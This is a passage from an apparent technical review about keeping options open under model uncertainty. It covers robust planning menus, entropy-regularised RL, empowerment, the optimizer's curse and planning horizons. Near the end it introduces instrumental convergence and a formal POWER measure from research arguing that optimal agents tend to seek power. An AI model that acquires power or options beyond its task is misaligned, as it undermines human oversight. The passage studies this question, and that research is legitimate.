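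The traveller's choice follows the same pattern. When closures are independent, raising the highest possible closure rate from 0 to 0.2 lowers the pass's worst-case value by 20 points but the junction's by only 0.8, so uncertainty about the closure rate strengthens the case for keeping routes open. When the worst case can include the routes closing together, both values fall by 20 points and the pass stays ahead.

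### Menus of acceptable actions

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, use robust planning to preserve choice directly. An ordinary policy gives one action for each state, but theirs gives a menu of actions from which a person can pick. They want the menus to be as long as possible, on condition that no sequence of picks loses too much under any plausible model. For a set of menus Π, they define the loss from state s as

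L(s) = max over M in 𝒰 of [V*(s, M) − W(s, M, Π)].

Here 𝒰 is the uncertainty set, V*(s, M) is the best value available if model M is true, and W(s, M, Π) is the value if someone always makes the worst pick from the menus. The loss is therefore a worst-case regret that also accounts for bad picks. A set of menus is acceptable if the loss stays within a chosen limit from every state.

Checking each choice separately isn't enough, because small losses add up. If each year's pick could lose 0.005 units and the planner discounts later years by 3% a year, ten years of poor picks could lose about 0.044 units. A limit of 0.03 on the total loss would rule out those menus.

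Song and Marrero prove that two parts of the task are NP-hard. The first is deciding whether any model in a rectangular set breaks the limit, which is hard even when every menu contains only one action. The second is finding the acceptable menus with the highest total when some actions count for more than others, which is hard even when the planner knows the true model. Testing only the extreme models in the set can miss the largest loss. In one three-state example, the largest loss at the extremes was about 1.43, but a model in the interior gave about 1.63.

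Their method therefore calculates an upper bound on the loss, which is easier to compute than the loss itself. It starts with menus whose bound is within the limit and adds actions one at a time, keeping each one only if the bound stays within that limit. The resulting menus are safe for every model in the set, though they may be shorter than necessary.

### Menus shrink as uncertainty grows

The loss is a maximum over the uncertainty set, so adding models to the set can raise the loss but never lower it. The largest acceptable menus can therefore only stay the same or shrink as uncertainty grows.

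Song and Marrero measured the effect in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 144 states and eight actions in each, or 1,152 state-action pairs. The menus kept all 1,152 pairs when planning used a single average model, and 950 when the uncertainty set spanned ten models of different patients. Song and Marrero had chosen the loss limit so that some choice would remain at full uncertainty. In a separate test with much stricter limits, no acceptable menus existed at a quarter of the full uncertainty or more.

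In a test with 432 randomly generated problems, the method found acceptable menus in all 48 cases without uncertainty. With any uncertainty, it found none in problems with eight or more states. Much of this failure is due to rectangularity. For the ten sepsis models, for example, a menu could pass the simpler of Song and Marrero's two bounds only if the loss limit was above 26.41, because the rectangular set included combinations that no patient in the ten models had. Yet one policy lost less than 4.45 on the ten models themselves.

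### The blood-pressure study

Song and Marrero's main application avoids this problem because a few uncertain quantities affect many states together. They modelled drug treatment for high blood pressure over ten yearly decisions, with up to 196 drug combinations. The patients came from a US health survey and represented 66.5 million adults aged 40 to 60. For about half of these adults, the only option in the model was no treatment, so the study concerns the other 32.0 million.

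Each patient's future blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL ("good") cholesterol were uncertain. For each of these, a single unknown number set how high or low the patient's path ran within its forecast band, and it stayed the same in every later year. The researchers measured results in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and set the loss limit at 0.03 QALYs, or about eleven days.

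The method certified plans with alternatives for 93.6% of the 32.0 million adults. Another 0.7% had an acceptable plan with only one treatment at each point. For 3.4%, the researchers proved that no plan could meet the limit under every forecast, and the remaining 2.2% of cases were unresolved. Averaged over every year and state of health, the typical patient with certified alternatives had about 3.5 treatments to choose from.

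When the researchers built menus from the central forecast alone, the plans met the limit across all the forecasts for only 0.2% of adults. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler method, because it keeps adding treatments as long as the loss stays within the limit on the central forecast, so it tends to leave little room for error. Even so, among the plans that failed, the largest loss in a sample of 27 forecasts was typically 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit.

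Wider forecast bands reduced the number of patients with certified alternatives. In a group of 244 patients chosen to cover a range of cases, all had certified alternatives when the bands had zero width or half the width used in the main study. At least 234 had them at the main study's width, and at least 155 had them at twice that width.

Most of the patients for whom no plan could work had a low estimated risk of heart disease and stroke, and many possible treatments. In the model, the best plan for them used few drugs if their risk stayed low, but much more intensive treatment if it rose. No single plan came close enough to the best one in both cases. Having many possible treatments didn't help, because the right one depended on which forecast was true, and the plan had to work under either.

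These results come from a model, not from treating patients. The main analysis also assumes that the drugs' effects are known exactly, so it tests the menus against forecast errors but not against errors about the treatments.

### Several actions now or several routes later

A long menu differs from a position with many routes because a menu contains the actions that are acceptable now, while the argument for keeping routes open concerns what the agent will be able to do later. For example, about 27% of the adults with certified alternatives had only one allowed treatment while healthy in the first year, but gained others in later years or after their health changed.

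The two can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the traveller sets a loss limit of 5 points. With a perfect map, she loses nothing by taking the pass and exactly 5 points by taking the junction, so both are acceptable. If one or two roads may be closed, she could lose 95 points by taking the pass, so it is no longer acceptable. She has fewer acceptable actions than before, but the one that remains leads to the place with three routes.

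The guarantees also differ. Song and Marrero's limit holds however people choose from the menus, even if nobody finds out which forecast was right, whereas the junction's advantage over the pass depends on the traveller finding out which roads are closed and choosing accordingly.

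## Do agents that learn many routes cope better when the world changes?

Song and Marrero's planner started with a set of models. Many agents have no such set and instead learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state, so an agent trained this way may learn only one route.

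Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent a bonus for varying its actions. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the policy's entropy there is

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s).

This is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and ln n if it chooses equally among n actions. The agent maximises the expected sum of

reward + α × H(s),

where α, the entropy weight, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this rule chooses an action worth α less than another about 37% as often. It therefore varies freely among options of similar value and hardly at all where one option is far better.

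Suppose the traveller's map shows every road as open. The pass leads to a single road, so it earns no entropy bonus and is worth 90 points. The junction leads to three equally good roads, so it is worth 85 + α ln 3, or about 85 + 1.1α. The traveller therefore prefers the junction if α is above about 4.6 points. With the same map, the traveller would choose the pass under expected utility, stretched outcomes or Hansen and Sargent's penalty. The entropy bonus can favour the junction because it doesn't depend on the map showing any risk. For the same reason, it gives the traveller no basis for deciding how large α should be. Like Rosenhead's ratio, it also counts duplicates, so redrawing one road as two lanes would raise the bonus to α ln 4.

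### Which changes a varied policy resists

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove that the bonus protects an agent when the world changes. As in robust MDPs, they imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then alters the transition probabilities. To do well on a positive reward r in the altered world, the agent has to train on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

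r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(s′ | s, a).

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. Because of the logarithm, a fall in reward from 2 to 1 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 50. The entropy term favours places where outcomes were already unpredictable in training, which should be harder for the opponent to exploit.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the agent's worst-case score, counting both reward and entropy bonus:

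worst-case score ≥ T × exp(J),

where J is the maximum-entropy objective in the training world with the pessimistic reward. The worst case covers every world whose average difference from the training world is at most ε, which works like a budget for the opponent. An accompanying lemma shows that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more varied policy has protection against a larger set of changes. The opponent can spend the budget on large changes in a few places or small changes in many.

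The bound can't be exactly right as printed. In a one-step task where three actions all lead to the same place and each earn 50 points, an agent that chooses equally among them has J = ln 50 + ln 3, so the formula guarantees a score of at least 150. The agent scores only about 51 even if nothing changes. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier formulas left out either the entropy weight or the opponent's budget. In their own bound, which concerns a related bonus, a larger budget lowers the guaranteed return. So Eysenbach and Levine's theorem is better evidence of which kinds of change a varied policy can withstand than of how much reward it will keep.

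It also doesn't cover a road that has disappeared. The measured difference between the two worlds grows without limit as a move that was possible in training becomes impossible, so a completely closed road exceeds the budget however varied the policy is. A road that has only become unreliable can still fall within the budget.

Eysenbach and Levine list other limits. Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how unpredictable each state is, unless all states are equally unpredictable. The set of changes covered by the protection also differs from the sets that robust control usually assumes, and they don't know whether the protection extends to those.

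### Tests with new obstacles

The experiments went beyond the theorem by blocking routes outright. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, then was tested with a barrier in the way. The agent trained without the entropy bonus had learned one route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got round it.

Adding random noise to the standard agent's actions didn't work as well as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the agent had to pass between costly regions early on and then cross open ground. The maximum-entropy agent kept to a narrow path at first and varied its route later, so it often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard agent always hit it. Adding noise let the standard agent get past the obstacle, but also made it stray into the costly regions.

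In another test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and for each policy a search algorithm looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 or 2 cm only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In the test where the researchers knocked the puck sideways partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest weight on the entropy bonus coped with the bigger knocks.

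The barrier test favours variety because the barrier blocked the standard agent's usual route. Suppose one of the junction's three roads closes, each with equal probability, and the traveller gets no warning and can't turn back. Her chance of getting through is 2/3 whether she always takes the middle road or picks a road at random. Picking at random does protect her from an opponent who closes the road she is known to use.

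Variety can raise average performance if the agent gets another try. An agent that always makes the same move from a given position will get stuck at an unexpected wall, repeating that move indefinitely. One that varies its actions will eventually try something else, so it can benefit from a spare route without understanding that the world has changed.

### Varied actions and varied places

An agent can vary its actions a lot and still follow roughly the same path. Ashlag and colleagues therefore compared the usual bonus for policy entropy, which rewards varied actions, with a bonus for state entropy, which rewards spreading time over many states. They argue that policy entropy tends to add noise around a single path, whereas state entropy encourages the agent to use several good paths.

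The researchers repeated the puck test with a wall between the puck and the goal, using 25 training runs for each method and 200 test episodes per policy. Agents trained with state entropy succeeded substantially more often than those trained with policy entropy alone. The same was true in a grid world where the researchers placed large walls at random, so the advantage doesn't depend on blocking the path one agent usually takes. When they scattered many small obstacles instead, both bonuses helped, and policy entropy did slightly better.

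This partly contradicts Eysenbach and Levine, whose agent got past a barrier with policy entropy alone. The weight given to the entropy bonus may explain some of the difference. Ashlag and colleagues used the largest weight that lowered performance in the unchanged world by less than 5%, while Eysenbach and Levine found protection only at large weights. The state-entropy agents also received some policy entropy to keep training stable, so the comparison is between policy entropy alone and a mixture of policy and state entropy.

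State entropy needs more data, and when the researchers estimated it from only a few runs at a time, it could protect less well than policy entropy. The longest possible route to the goal visits the most states, so an agent judged on a single run can score highly by following that one bad route every time.

Ashlag and colleagues also proved that no bonus of this kind can exactly measure robustness to changed transitions. If every state gives the same reward, changing where actions lead can't change the return, so the correct adjustment for such changes is zero. A bonus that depends only on the policy and the training world ignores the rewards, so to be zero in that case it would have to be zero in every case. The same argument applies to any count of available moves that ignores what they lead to. They also showed that for any entropy weight, there are tasks in which the bonus worsens the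 agent's average result in its worst episodes by an arbitrarily large amount.

Results are also mixed when the agent's observations are noisy. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests on two simulated physical systems. A moderate entropy weight made the controllers more robust in both. Raising the weight further helped more in one system but reduced robustness in the other.

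### When the bonus misleads

The bonus can also make an agent choose badly in a world that hasn't changed. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that chooses numbers between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state it earns 1 point if its next number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 point whatever it does.

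The agent should obviously go to the good state and choose a number near zero. But the entropy of an even choice over an interval of width w is ln w. With an entropy weight of 1, and ignoring a small discount, the two states are worth

good: 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.6
bad: −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.3.

The agent therefore prefers the bad state, where it has many options and all of them fail. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy method, learned this mistake. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the comparison method without a maximum-entropy objective, learned the right choice. By the same arithmetic, an entropy weight below about 0.87 would have avoided the error.

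Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any decision problem, they could add states that leave the truly best policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst one available. More training doesn't help, because this bad policy is the one that maximises the maximum-entropy objective.

In one set of experiments, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At some moments in these tasks, only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one that required finding a way round a wall. It controlled the vehicle and quadrotor better when it could ignore its entropy bonus wherever the bonus distorted its value estimates too much. These experiments didn't test how the agents coped with later changes, but robustness is of little use to an agent that can't do its task.

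### Knowing many routes and standing where they begin

A traveller who knows all three roads from the junction has a varied policy, but she is badly placed if she is standing at the pass. If she is at the junction but has learned only the middle road, she is well placed but can't use her position. The tests with barriers and moved holes concern the variety of the policy, since both agents faced the same task from the same starting point.

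Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, come closer to testing whether an agent's position protects it. They trained agents with an entropy bonus and a large penalty for failure, then made each agent always take its most likely action. This removed the variety in its behavior, so any remaining protection had to come from where the agent had learned to go.

One task was a grid with a cliff. Beside the cliff, the agent had three safe moves instead of four, which limited its entropy to ln 3 instead of ln 4. It earned a smaller entropy bonus there, so it learned to stay away from the cliff. With a larger entropy weight, the agent took a wider detour and reached its target later, and if the weight was too large, it might never reach the target.

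In another task, the reward encouraged an agent to lean a pendulum as close as possible to 40 degrees, and the agent failed if the pendulum passed 90 degrees. Agents trained with larger entropy weights kept it more upright. When the researchers added random disturbances absent from training, these agents withstood stronger ones without failing. A simulated hopping robot showed the same pattern, but it moved more slowly, and some agents learned to stand still.

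This is evidence that an entropy bonus can lead an agent to a better position as well as teach it more routes. The failure penalty helps by making unsafe actions unattractive enough that they add little to the bonus. Massiani and colleagues found that a large enough entropy weight outweighs any fixed penalty. They tested only disturbances to the agent's actions and did not test what happens when a route is closed.

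### Empowerment

Empowerment measures the agent's position directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information an agent could send through its actions to its own later observations. In symbols, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)],

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is what it later observes, and p(a) is a probability for each action. H(S′) measures how varied the outcomes are, and H(S′ | A) how unpredictable they remain once the action is known. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel and usually measure it in bits.

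Without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013). In a small maze, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cell, where the agent could reach about 11 places, to 5.52 bits in the most open one, where it could reach about 46.

Suppose an agent can step left or right. If both steps always work, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the floor is slippery and a step goes the wrong way with probability f, it has

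1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

Empowerment is 0.53 bits when f, the chance that a step goes the wrong way, is 0.1. It falls to 0.19 bits at f = 0.25 and to zero at f = 0.5, when the agent's choice makes no difference. If one step in ten leaves the agent where it was instead of sending it the wrong way, empowerment is 0.9 bits. The intended step succeeds 90% of the time both in this case and at f = 0.1, so empowerment differs from the chance of reaching a chosen place. In a simulation in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), empowerment collapsed as noise increased and repairs took more resources.

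Empowerment also counts the different outcomes an agent can reach, however many routes lead to each. If all three roads from the junction are open and lead to the same goal, a traveller who observes only her final position has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If she observes her position halfway along, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The entropy bonus counts all three roads in either case. An agent that maximises empowerment may therefore ignore spare routes to a fixed goal, though it would value positions from which it could reach many different goals.

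Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that empowerment depends on the state, the world's dynamics and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. The probabilities p(a) in the formula are used to score the state and needn't resemble how the agent behaves. An agent that seeks empowerment may take the same action every time if that action leads to a state with more options.

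Klyubin and colleagues showed this with a pole hinged to a cart. The controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and at each step it chose the push that led to the state with the highest empowerment over the next ten actions. It kept the pole upright even though it had not been given that goal. Once the pole leans too far, no push can bring it back up and empowerment drops to zero, so the controller avoids those states.

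Their calculation assumes that the agent commits to all ten actions in advance, so it leaves out the benefit of looking and then switching, which the junction's value depends on. Newer "closed-loop" versions count policies that can react to what the agent sees. Another difficulty is that an agent has to calculate empowerment from its own beliefs, so a traveller whose map shows roads that don't exist will overestimate her options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in the real world from the control it believes it has.

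### Recent tests of empowerment

Until recently, researchers could calculate empowerment only in small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it in larger ones by training two policies together. One learns a set of distinguishable skills, and the number it can carry out from a state is used to estimate that state's empowerment. The other learns to reach states where the estimate is high. This corresponds closely to knowing many routes and going to where they begin.

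Without any reward for completing a task, a simulated four-legged robot walked to the centre of its arena, away from the walls, then used different skills to move off in different directions. A robot gripper moved next to a set of blocks and stayed there until it used a skill to knock them in one direction or another. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent gathered materials, made tools and avoided or killed enemies. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without rewards.

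The agents' behavior depended on which outcomes the researchers chose to count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only changes to the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to lower its own health. They also didn't change the worlds after training, so their results show that agents can find well-placed states, but not whether those states protect them when a route closes.

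Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. They report that a version of empowerment that accounts for feedback copes better with noise. Solutions to noise-free problems also worked in noisy and sometimes hostile versions of the same problems, because the agent kept a reserve of empowerment.

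## When do model errors make a position with many routes look better than it is?

A model that includes routes that don't exist will make a position look better than it is. Errors in the estimated values of routes can do the same, even when the estimates are too low as often as they are too high, because an agent that judges its position by the highest estimate will tend to pick a route it has overrated.

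The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out their simplest example. Three options are each worth 0. The estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With two options the figure is 0.56, with ten 1.54, and with a hundred 2.51. If ten routes are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a position that leads to all ten will look 15.4 points better than it is, on average.

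The curse doesn't depend on normal errors. Let ṽ stand for an estimate and v for a true value, and let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is really best. Then

ṽᵢ − vᵢ ≥ ṽᵢ − vⱼ ≥ ṽⱼ − vⱼ.

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i. If the estimates are right on average, ṽⱼ − vⱼ averages zero, so the agent's disappointment with its choice, ṽᵢ − vᵢ, averages zero or more.

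### Why the error favours the junction

Suppose that every road is open, so the pass is worth 90 points and the junction 85, but the traveller's estimate for each road has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Only one road leads on from the pass, so her estimate for the pass averages 90. Her estimate for the junction comes from the best-looking of its three roads, which on average seems 8.5 points better than it is, so that estimate averages 93.5. On average, the junction looks 3.5 points better than the pass, although it is 5 points worse.

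The value of flexibility is also the average of a maximum, but it depends on the roads themselves varying and the traveller seeing which is best before she chooses. Here only her estimates vary, so the apparent gain is not real.

Meeting points between routes make the overestimate larger. Suppose that in the journey of ten stages with three parallel links at each, the estimate for each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On three separate roads, the errors along each road partly cancel, and the best-looking road seems about 2.7 points better than it is. Roads that meet after every stage gave the best protection against random closures, but they also produce the largest overestimate, 8.5 points, because the planner can pick the most overrated link at each stage.

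The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If they are two apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21. The original paper gave these overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Having one clearly superior route therefore helps less than the paper first reported.

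Shared errors also weaken the curse. For example, the estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all depend on the same guess about how much oil it holds. If that guess is too high, every option looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the ten routes above would look 10.9 points too good instead of 15.4.

### Shrinking the estimates

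Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent would have expected of such a route before estimating its value. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. The noisier the estimates, the further this pulls them towards the prior mean. As Ben-Haim notes, Smith and Winkler showed that an agent who chooses by the corrected estimates no longer suffers from the curse.

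Suppose ten routes have true values that vary around 60 points, with τ and σ both equal to 10, so w is 1/2. The highest estimate then averages 81.8, but the true value of that route averages only 70.9. Moving the estimate halfway back to 60 corrects it to 70.9, so half of the apparent gain from having ten routes was noise. If the routes were all equally good, w would be 0 and the correction would remove the whole gain.

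When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change which route looks best from a given position. It can change the choice between positions, because on average it lowers the best of ten estimates more than it lowers a single estimate. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the order of the routes. With the same prior, a familiar road estimated at 80 points with an error of 5 shrinks to 76, while an unfamiliar one estimated at 90 with an error of 20 shrinks to 66.

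The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the agent estimates the noise. If the traveller in the ten-route example believes σ is 5, she will correct the highest estimate to 77.4, which is 6.5 points too high. If she believes σ is 20, she will correct it to 64.4, which is 6.5 points too low. An agent that overestimates its own errors will therefore undervalue a position that does offer a better choice of routes.

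Ben-Haim objects that the agent may have no good source for these probabilities. He suggests that it instead set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can absorb the largest error before falling below it. For a single option, that tolerance is

(estimate − minimum) / s,

where s is a scale for the errors in that estimate. If the minimum is 60 points, the familiar road scores 4 and the unfamiliar one 1.5. If the minimum is 85, they score 0 and 0.25, so the order reverses. This method needs no prior, but it still requires the agent to know how noisy each estimate is relative to the others.

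### Why planners with poor models look less far ahead

Another defence is to compare fewer plans, which a planner can do by looking fewer steps ahead. With two choices at every step, there are 1,024 ten-step sequences and about a million twenty-step sequences, so a planner that looks further ahead chooses from many more noisy estimates. Errors also build up along each sequence.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent with a model learned from limited data can earn more by planning with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its goal. Let γ₀ be the goal's discount factor and γ the one used for planning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent loses no more than

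R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n].

Here R is the largest reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions in each state, and n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. N is the number of policies that are best at γ under at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ₀. The second is the loss from model errors, which falls as the agent gathers data but rises with γ, partly because N rises. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be best. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best once γ is high enough. A longer horizon therefore gives the agent more policies that it could overrate.

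Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs of that size, with γ₀ at 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The agent learned its model from between 5 and 50 random journeys of ten steps each. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps. These MDPs probably exaggerate the benefit of short horizons, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, leaving little long-range structure to plan for.

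*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the result and tested the bound. In the same kind of random world, a planner following the bound would ignore the future entirely with fewer than about 50,000 observations of each action in each state, and use the full horizon with more than about 900,000. The bound explains why the best horizon grows with data, but it is too loose to use for choosing a horizon.

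### Horizons in recent world models

Tests on neural-network world models show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a model for controlling simulated machines. At each step, its planner simulates many action sequences, carries out the first action of its chosen plan and plans again. The researchers kept the trained model fixed and changed only how many steps the planner looked ahead. The table gives the total reward.

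| Task | 6 steps ahead | Best horizon | 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Reaching for a target | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |

The model's prediction error was roughly 8 to 16 times as high at 20 steps as at 3, but this alone doesn't explain the drop in reward. The error was highest on the reaching task, where reward fell by 16%, yet reward fell by 86% on the finger task. The planner also tried the same number of sequences at every horizon, so part of the decline may be due to a less thorough search at longer horizons.

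The same study tested how often the model picked the best plan from 64 candidate sequences of actions. Across 600 situations, the plan it ranked first was actually the best 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, an established alternative. Both did far better than chance, which is below 2%, but both usually picked a plan that was not the best.

A model's predictions can improve without making it safe to plan for more distant goals. Singh (2026) found this in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* when reproducing LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images. The agent moves between two rooms joined by one door. Singh tested three trained versions on goals that a recorded journey had reached 25 or 100 frames after the agent's starting point. In the table, a prediction error of 1 would mean the model did no better than assuming that nothing moves.

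| Version | One-step prediction error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The versions that predicted better were more successful at reaching near goals, but the least accurate version was by far the best at reaching far ones. With 50 steps, the two more accurate versions finished further from the far goals, on average, than an agent acting at random, because they tended to overshoot.

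This is weak evidence about why accuracy failed to help. Singh trained each version only once, and the least accurate version also saw one past frame instead of three. The planner chose about 25 steps of movement at a time, so the experiment tested distant goals, not a longer planning horizon. The experiment does show that an agent can't infer from accurate one-step predictions that its plans for distant goals are sound.

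### How a short horizon can cancel the hedge

A shorter horizon limits the damage from model errors, but it also makes spare routes look less valuable, because they pay off late. Suppose that the traveller loses the 10 points for the pass or the 15 for the junction immediately, and reaches the goal t steps later. With an independent closure rate of 10%, the junction raises her chance of arriving from 90% to 99.9%, so its advantage over the pass is

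9.9γᵗ − 5.

The junction is better for goals up to 67 steps away at γ = 0.99, but only up to 6 steps away at γ = 0.9. If the traveller lowers γ because she doubts her map, she can end up choosing the pass, even though those doubts were her reason for preferring the junction. Lowering γ also shrinks other advantages that come late, including power.

A planner can reduce this conflict in several ways. HaM-World's planner adds an estimate of later rewards to the end of each imagined sequence, so even a six-step plan can account for a distant spare route if the estimate includes that route's value. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, based on the model's cumulative error nearby. A traveller could then plan far ahead in familiar country and only a short way elsewhere.

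Arumugam and colleagues did not change the discount factor, but had the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. This reduced losses much as a shorter horizon does. It may also work better as a hedge, because a planner that allows for its own mistakes tends to avoid positions where one mistake is fatal.

Shrinking an estimated model toward a prior can also lengthen the best planning horizon. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) mixes an estimated model with prior knowledge of similar worlds. In its illustration, giving more weight to the prior lowered the loss and raised the best discount factor. But the prior was the true average of those worlds, which an agent in an unfamiliar world would not have.

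### Paying to keep routes open

Many routes stay usable only if someone maintains them, for example by clearing a track or renewing a permit. If the closure rate is e and closures are independent, adding a road to k existing ones raises the traveller's expected points by

100eᵏ(1 − e).

At a closure rate of 10%, a second road adds 9 points and a third adds 0.9. If upkeep takes 2 points per road, the second is worth keeping but the third is not. At a closure rate of 30%, the third adds 6.3 points and is worth keeping too.

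The optimizer's curse can lead an agent to maintain too many routes. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, moving from two equally good roads to three raises the highest estimate by about 2.8 points through noise alone. That would be enough to convince the traveller that the third road was worth its upkeep, even if it added nothing.

People also give up too much to keep options open, though apparently for a different reason. *Keeping Doors Open*, a 2004 paper by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely, reports four experiments. In the basic computer game, a player had 100 clicks to use in three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a small random sum, and moving to another room used up a click. The rooms paid the same on average, so players had little to gain by moving.

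For some players, the doors of the rooms they weren't in shrank with every click and disappeared after 15 clicks without a visit. Visiting a room restored its door to full size. These players switched rooms more often than players whose doors always stayed open, and by Ariely's later account they earned about 15% less. Under these rules, keeping all three doors open takes about one click in seven at minimum.

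The habit persisted when players had information about the payoffs, gained experience or faced a more obvious penalty for switching. In the last experiment, players still tried to stop doors from disappearing, even though they could bring them back and so losing one hardly reduced their options. Shin and Ariely took this as initial evidence that the players disliked losing options more than they valued flexibility. The game doesn't show that people keep too many routes open when their model may be wrong, because the rooms were close substitutes and none would stop paying.

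Other experiments suggest that people also value control over what happens. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Prachi Mistry and Mimi Liljeholm, 2016) reported that people choosing between pairs of gambling actions preferred pairs whose two actions had more distinct outcomes, even when the expected winnings and the unpredictability of the outcomes were held constant.

The measure of distinctness equals the bracketed term in the empowerment formula when the agent is equally likely to take either action. A preference for distinct outcomes is useful to someone whose wants may change but, like empowerment, it gives no reason to keep a second route to the same goal.

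## Is keeping routes open the same as seeking power?

A traveller who chooses the junction wants several ways to reach one goal. Some researchers who study advanced AI see a similar preference for open options as a step towards power. Their argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for the same means. Whether an agent wants to cure a disease or prove a theorem, it will usually do better if it survives and has money. If this holds for power in general, an agent that keeps its options open may be acquiring power, whatever its reason for wanting them.

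### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put this idea into mathematical form. They understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and define a state's POWER as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state and so represents a goal. V*(s, R) is the value of starting at s and pursuing that goal perfectly, and E is the average over many possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

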